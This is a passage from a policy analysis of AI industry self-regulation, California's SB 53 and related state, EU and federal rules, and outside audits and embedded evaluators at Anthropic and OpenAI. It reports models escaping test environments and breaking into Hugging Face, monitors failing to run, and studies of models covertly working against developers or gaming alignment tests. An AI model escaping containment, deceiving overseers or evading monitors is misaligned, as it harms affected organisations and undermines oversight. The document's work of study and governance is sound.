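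The institute also wrote many of the industry's technical standards, which the government adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach. When the White House accord's signatories develop shared standards, they could easily set them just as low, since all six have to agree.

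### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

According to Andrew King's later work, described in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the more effective programmes have outside pressure and impartial checks. The chemical and nuclear cases suggest two more conditions: companies suffer from one another's accidents, and they can exclude those that don't cooperate.

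| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of state action | No agency enforced the codes | The NRC could shut a plant |
| Shared exposure | Mostly reputation | Reputation and the industry's survival |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, later peer review | About 20 people, with two weeks on site |
| Exclusion | Possible but unused | Likely loss of insurance |

#### A credible threat of state action

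AI developers in the United States don't need a federal licence to release a model, so no regulator can threaten to suspend their licence. The accord's vague mention of future laws is no substitute for that threat, and the California attorney general's power to take OpenAI to court applies only to that company.

Finance shows the risk of relying on cooperation alone. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

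#### Shared exposure to one company's accident

AI companies are somewhat exposed to the consequences of one another's failures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the FTC sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nonprofits sued five companies in November. A much worse incident would probably bring new rules for the whole industry.

But a developer can also gain from a rival's trouble. According to slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, nuclear power was unusual because the utilities served different regions and competed little, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. When OpenAI slowed its work in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

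When one company's failures hurt the others, companies can also end up protecting their image instead of the public. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies once Responsible Care existed. The programme did little to reduce emissions, so some of that protection may have been undeserved.

#### Inspection by people with access

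INPO's visiting inspectors came from other utilities, an arrangement that would be very hard to copy in AI. Anthropic is unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks studying an unreleased model. A permanent body with its own staff could avoid this problem if it paid well enough to recruit people who understand the systems. Even if AI salaries made such a body several times more expensive than INPO, it would be a small expense for companies of this size.

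The accord's outside auditors are a possible start, but each auditor will work for the company that hires it. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), by contrast, compared every plant with all the others, and their results went to people who could embarrass, help or report the worst performer.

#### Excluding defectors

The accord has no procedure for expelling a company, and expulsion would do a member little harm beyond bad publicity. Insurance gave INPO much of its power over its members, but Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for insurers to cover. Large customers could refuse to buy from a developer that failed its inspections, and Nvidia, which signed the accord, could in theory refuse to sell it chips. Companies that organised either boycott together would risk breaking competition law, and King and Lenox note that the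 same law limited what the chemical association could do to its members.

#### Can anyone measure the risk?

A common objection is that AI risks are too hard to measure for self-regulation to work. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many industries. There is no equivalent register for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

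Nuclear meltdowns are so rare that counting them reveals little about whether a particular plant is safe. INPO therefore tracked warning signs such as the performance of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation. An AI inspectorate could similarly count the times a model left its test environment, a monitor failed to run, or a company released a model without a required test. OpenAI's July break-in involved at least two of these failures.

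The comparison between nuclear power and AI is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a failed cooling pump can lead to a meltdown, while AI researchers disagree about which test results point to a catastrophe. Coglianese and Lazer's approach suits poorly understood hazards, because a regulator can require careful planning without being able to measure the result. But the same uncertainty makes it easier for a company to produce a convincing plan that changes very little, and harder for an inspector to prove that the plan is inadequate.

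## What changes when a law makes a company follow its own safety framework?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law to make AI developers follow safety plans that they write themselves. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The leading companies were already writing and publishing frameworks, so the main change is the duty to comply with them. A large developer now breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, even if it misled nobody about it.

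### What SB 53 requires

The law's requirements depend on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers need a framework, and the penalty clause mentions only them. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore release a frontier model without the required report and owe no penalty under this law.

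The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no standard for any of them. For example, a developer has to explain how it defines its danger thresholds but can set them wherever it likes.

The ninth subject is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". SB 53 has very little else on who should be in charge of safety, and it doesn't require a safety officer or a board committee. But whatever the company writes under this heading becomes binding. If a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, a release without that approval breaks the law, even though the committee's own charter gives outsiders no rights. A company can avoid this by leaving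 the committee's powers out of the framework. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the company's Frontier Governance Framework provides for sending it material updates only "for oversight", so the framework creates a much weaker legal duty than the committee's actual power would suggest.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they then have 30 days to publish it with a justification, which no one has to accept. A company could weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on 2 March, but the law's text is unclear on this point.

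SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is useful because, unlike the FTC's rule on deception, it doesn't depend on what a consumer would think or buy. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers must report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without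 naming companies. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

| Question | What SB 53 settles | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The large developer | Which person or body inside the company is responsible |
| What must they do, and by when? | Cover ten subjects; meet deadlines for publishing and reporting | Where the danger thresholds lie, which tests to run and what follows a bad result |
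| Who can demand it? | The attorney general alone | Whether to give anyone else a right, for example in a contract |
| How would they learn of a breach? | Public reports, confidential incident reports and protected disclosures by some staff | Whether any outsider checks the claims |
| What follows a breach? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Whether to withdraw the model or repeat the test |
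| Can the company rewrite it alone? | Yes, but it must publish and justify material changes | What the new version contains |

SB 53 is weakest on detecting breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. The advocacy group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

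In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by a Washington think tank. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom had vetoed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before.

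### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties ten times as high as the current ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law.

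Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as following a common template, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Only Illinois requires large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
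|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York's, plus annual outside audits and an internal reporting channel for staff | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
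| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

CSIS found that the toughest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends the modest approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

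#### Europe's rules on who is responsible

A company can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. CSIS notes that the EU regime covers more models than any of the state laws and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation.

The code goes much further than SB 53 on governance. It describes who should hold each of its four risk roles:

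- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the body responsible for oversight.

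Under SB 53, a company could give all four jobs to its head of product and say so in its framework. The code would require it to explain why it had departed from the expected arrangement. The code presumes that a developer can comply by making these appointments, but it qualifies them with "as appropriate", so a developer could propose a different arrangement. The AI Office would then decide whether that arrangement was adequate.

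Europe also differs from California in who sees a company's framework. Companies that sign the code send their full frameworks to the AI Office within five business days of adopting or changing them. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risks. As a result, the AI Office sees more than California's attorney general, but the European public may see less than Californians do.

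### What a violation costs

According to Anthropic's securities filings, its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company earns SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in less than eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about 23 minutes.

An EU fine could be far larger than a California penalty. If Anthropic earned $17 billion each quarter, its annual turnover would be $68 billion, and a fine of 3 percent would be $2.04 billion. Matching that in California would take 2,040 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each.

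That comparison somewhat overstates Europe's current power over Anthropic, because the Commission bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, which would make the maximum fine $168 million. The maximum will rise steeply in 2027, when the Commission can use the company's 2026 turnover.

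SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so its total penalties are hard to predict. If a company promises to assess every model for four kinds of risk and then releases three models without those assessments, the attorney general might count three violations or twelve. The difference between $3 million and $12 million in penalties would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

The penalty clause also authorizes only monetary penalties, so it gives the attorney general no express power to make a company run a test or withdraw a model. The office could try to get a court order requiring those steps under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets it ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. SB 53 includes a provision that its duties don't limit remedies under other laws, which would help the office's case.

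### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53, in the dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Much of that argument depended on ambiguous wording, but the watchdog's September allegations are easier to check.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will then assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations this year.

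OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and published the results. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI publicly gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, even if it didn't use the promised tiers. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI may have assessed that risk privately. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results, so OpenAI would still have to explain why it hasn't published them.

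OpenAI's claim to be confident in its compliance could also matter legally, because SB 53 covers statements about compliance. If the attorney general concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework, the company might have to show that its claim was reasonable at the time. The attorney general's office can investigate such allegations without announcing it.

#### Break-ins that nobody had to report

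When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 didn't require the company to tell anyone. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that, according to the state, the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
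2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The fourth category comes closest to applying, because the models escaped their test environment. But escaping through a security weakness isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. So the law doesn't cover many of the near misses that a safety regulator would most want to study.

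The duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report incidents. If a company promises in its framework to monitor internal tests and the monitors don't run, it may have broken the law even if it has no incident to report. Whether that applies to OpenAI depends on how firmly it promised such monitoring in its framework.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, which it once opposed. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

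The proposed rule is better than the present one, but its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in, but not a model that reached the open internet and accessed nobody's data. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by requesting the rule, since it was already tightening its monitoring and its competitors would have faced the same requirement.

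#### The inquiry in Brussels

The first large test of the EU's powers may come from the same events. In October 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, including whether any of the victims were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

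The Act's research exemption is an obstacle for the Commission, because it covers research, testing and development on a model before its release, and both companies' models were under test when they broke out. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already questioning the Act's reach in October. The sources quoted by Stanciuc think the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk properly. The code gives that argument some support, since under it developers assess risks throughout a model's life and not only at release. If the exemption does apply, though, the threat of a 3 percent fine wouldn't cover the stage at which the most serious known incidents have happened.

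Europe's reporting duty has its own uncertainties. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers. The company has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks doubt about which events count as serious incidents may be part of the explanation.

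### Does the law reward weak frameworks?

Suppose one developer's framework promises two weeks of testing by outside experts before every release, while another's promises "appropriate evaluation". Both then release a model after three days of testing. Only the first has clearly broken SB 53, although the second may never have intended to do more testing. As with the law on deception, developers take less legal risk when they make vaguer promises.

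OpenAI's two frameworks show this effect, if Not For Private Gain is right that the one written for regulators is weaker. But OpenAI kept the stronger one, so the law did not make it give up its earlier promises. SB 53 may also still cover those promises. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description, whatever OpenAI calls it. The attorney general could argue that a company can't choose which of its safety policies the law applies to. OpenAI would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has published one.

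#### Minimum content

Supporters of these laws can point out that they require a framework to cover certain subjects. A developer that didn't mention thresholds or the security of its weights would break SB 53, however carefully it followed the rest. A company therefore can't legally leave out any of the ten required subjects, even an awkward one, but a vague paragraph on each might be enough.

The first subject on the list could become more demanding over time. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the White House accord's signatories agree on detailed standards, a large developer that ignored them would face questions about why. If a developer copied the standards into its framework, California could enforce them, even though nobody can enforce the accord itself.

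#### Public comparison

Publication lets outsiders see which company has promised less. The law firm Akerman compares framework laws to securities rules, which require companies to disclose information and leave buyers to judge it. This works for shares because professional analysts read the documents and investors can sell. AI frameworks have fewer expert readers, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers. Still, the Midas Project could make its September allegations only because SB 53 had led OpenAI to publish specific promises.

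*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies know most about managing these risks, so the law leaves them to design their own methods and explain their reasons. Governments then check the claims and learn what to require. The argument is persuasive for subjects nobody yet understands well, such as how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, but less so for basic ones. Legislators don't need years of evidence to decide that someone other than the head of product should check a model's safety. The report also accepts that California needs better ways to assess models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

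#### Standards set by someone else

The most direct way to prevent weak frameworks is to let someone outside the company judge whether they are good enough. The EU does this to some extent, because the AI Office can reject a developer's approach as inadequate. But a fixed standard can quickly go out of date, and a regulator may know less than the company it regulates. A law can reduce this problem by setting fixed requirements only for things that change slowly. For example, separating risk owners from risk monitors will probably make as much sense in five years as it does now, whereas a particular test of biological knowledge may be outdated within a year.

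### California's next version

California may soon set standards of its own. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a state agency that had worked with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards
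- require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting and require verified procedures for containing and shutting down models
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

These powers would change the answers to most of the six questions. A company could no longer lower the baseline by rewriting its framework, and the state could stop a dangerous model instead of fining its developer afterwards. The shutdown power is the most surprising, because CSIS had concluded only months earlier that such provisions had lost support. CSIS's reason was that SB 1047 contained one and none of the newer state bills did.

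The proposals would need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. California has already passed two laws that would help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. But SB 53 was also more ambitious when it was introduced than when it passed, and the new powers would cost the companies far more than writing a framework does.

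### What Congress might replace

A federal law could override all of these state rules. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to be created to challenge state AI laws, but Congress can displace those laws far more thoroughly than lawsuits can.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main ideas of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". It would give developers a single set of rules, but Newsom now wants California to go further, and the proposal would prevent that.

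The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties like those in SB 53 with regular outside audits, and would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that restriction.

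Obernolte and Trahan then backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes three levels of duty:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report on new models and critical incidents |
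| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending | Publish and follow a framework; have an outside auditor certify compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending | Have a licensed organisation judge every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The top level directly addresses the weak-rules objection. A very large developer couldn't comply just by following a vague framework, because the assessor would have to decide whether it reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessor would send its findings to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so management couldn't hold back an unwelcome report. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

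King identifies two gaps. The strictest checks apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent $20 billion on research before selling anything would escape them. Officials could raise the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

The bill's effect on state law is more worrying. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of those three laws. States could still regulate how people use AI systems. The California proposals for independent testing would probably conflict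 with the bill, but it is harder to predict whether a state shutdown power would survive.

The commentary also warns that the bill doesn't tie its override of state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, perhaps for violating companies' freedom of speech, the override might survive. Developers would then have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. The commentary suggests fixing this by adding one sentence to the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that a federal law should override state rules only narrowly, and only if it meets certain minimum conditions.

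Congress doesn't seem close to a decision. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's legislature could well act first, which would leave Congress with a stronger state law to copy or override.

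## What would an outside audit add?

Every promise and law described so far depends on somebody noticing a breach. California's attorney general has no regular way to check whether developers follow SB 53, and OpenAI's safety committee gets most of its information from management. An outside audit could find breaches that they would miss. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and the signatories of the White House accord are due to engage auditors by 31 December 2026.

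How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor does, and people use the word for at least three jobs.

| Job | Question | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model itself, ideally with its reasoning visible | That it showed a dangerous ability or habit, but not that it has none |
| Checking compliance | Did the company follow its own rules? | Records, system logs and staff | Whether the promised steps took place |
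| Judging adequacy | Are the rules good enough? | All of the above, plus the company's unpublished evidence about risk | Whether the evidence supports the company's claim that the risk is acceptable |

xAI's 50 percent limit for dishonesty on the MASK test involves all three jobs. A tester would run the test and report that a model lied 49 percent of the time. A compliance auditor would confirm that xAI had run the test before release and that the score was within the limit. Only someone judging adequacy would ask why a model that lies almost half the time should pass.

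Outsiders have mostly done the first job, often with little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR received no payment for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text.

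Testing a nearly finished model also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, a former nonprofit that is now a company testing models for deception, sells this kind of expertise, but the July incident supports its argument.

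### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for combining the three jobs. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now do related work.

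Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to put in an audit:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the proposal treats it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
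- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need methods that don't exist yet. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about something important.

Even a good audit today depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. That is tolerable if the worry is carelessness, but much less so if a company has a reason to hide a problem before a valuable launch.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, but no similar check exists for this risk.

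Cotra's objection is strong against anyone who claims to certify that a model is safe. It matters much less for compliance, since whether a monitor ran or a committee approved a release is an ordinary question of fact. To make the harder questions more manageable, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. If the evaluators can't reach an answer, readers can at least see which claim remains unproven.

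### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

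Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, which both get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements covering four organisations. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

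| Evaluator | What it examines | Time and access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up AI research | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions, but METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
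| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with selected models and records | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
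| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, and it will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Giving the committee these findings could matter more than the public report, because the committee can halt a release.

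The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally when they did so, so a similar rule could keep the public from learning about the next such case until the company chose to disclose it.

Outside auditors may also be limited in what they can publish from conversations with employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but auditors often first learn that something went wrong from an employee's remark. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such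 limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work isn't an audit, though it may well make models safer.

#### Who can end the access?

OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a fixed period. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment after their pilot, in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Anthropic says METR's access is ongoing, but no law requires the company to continue it.

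*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that comparing METR to a bank supervisor is misleading, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, though it would get very bad publicity. The publicity would be least damaging if the company let the arrangement lapse quietly between reports.

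### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times before its staff were embedded there. The most useful example is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. It was a fairly light judgement of adequacy. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that METR's embedded team now has. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

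They examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight narrower claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

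Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Anthropic and METR thus reached the same rating for different reasons. Limited capabilities will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, whereas effective training and safeguards might remain one.

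METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody reading only the public report could have reached that conclusion, and readers of the review still have to rely on METR's account of what the examples contained.

A review can also catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too crude to support much of a conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because better evidence had appeared since the report. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic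 based on the report alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

#### More access, less to publish

METR had access to much more information for its next assessment but could share much less of it with readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few companies would volunteer that about themselves, so it is valuable for an outsider to say it publicly.

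For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

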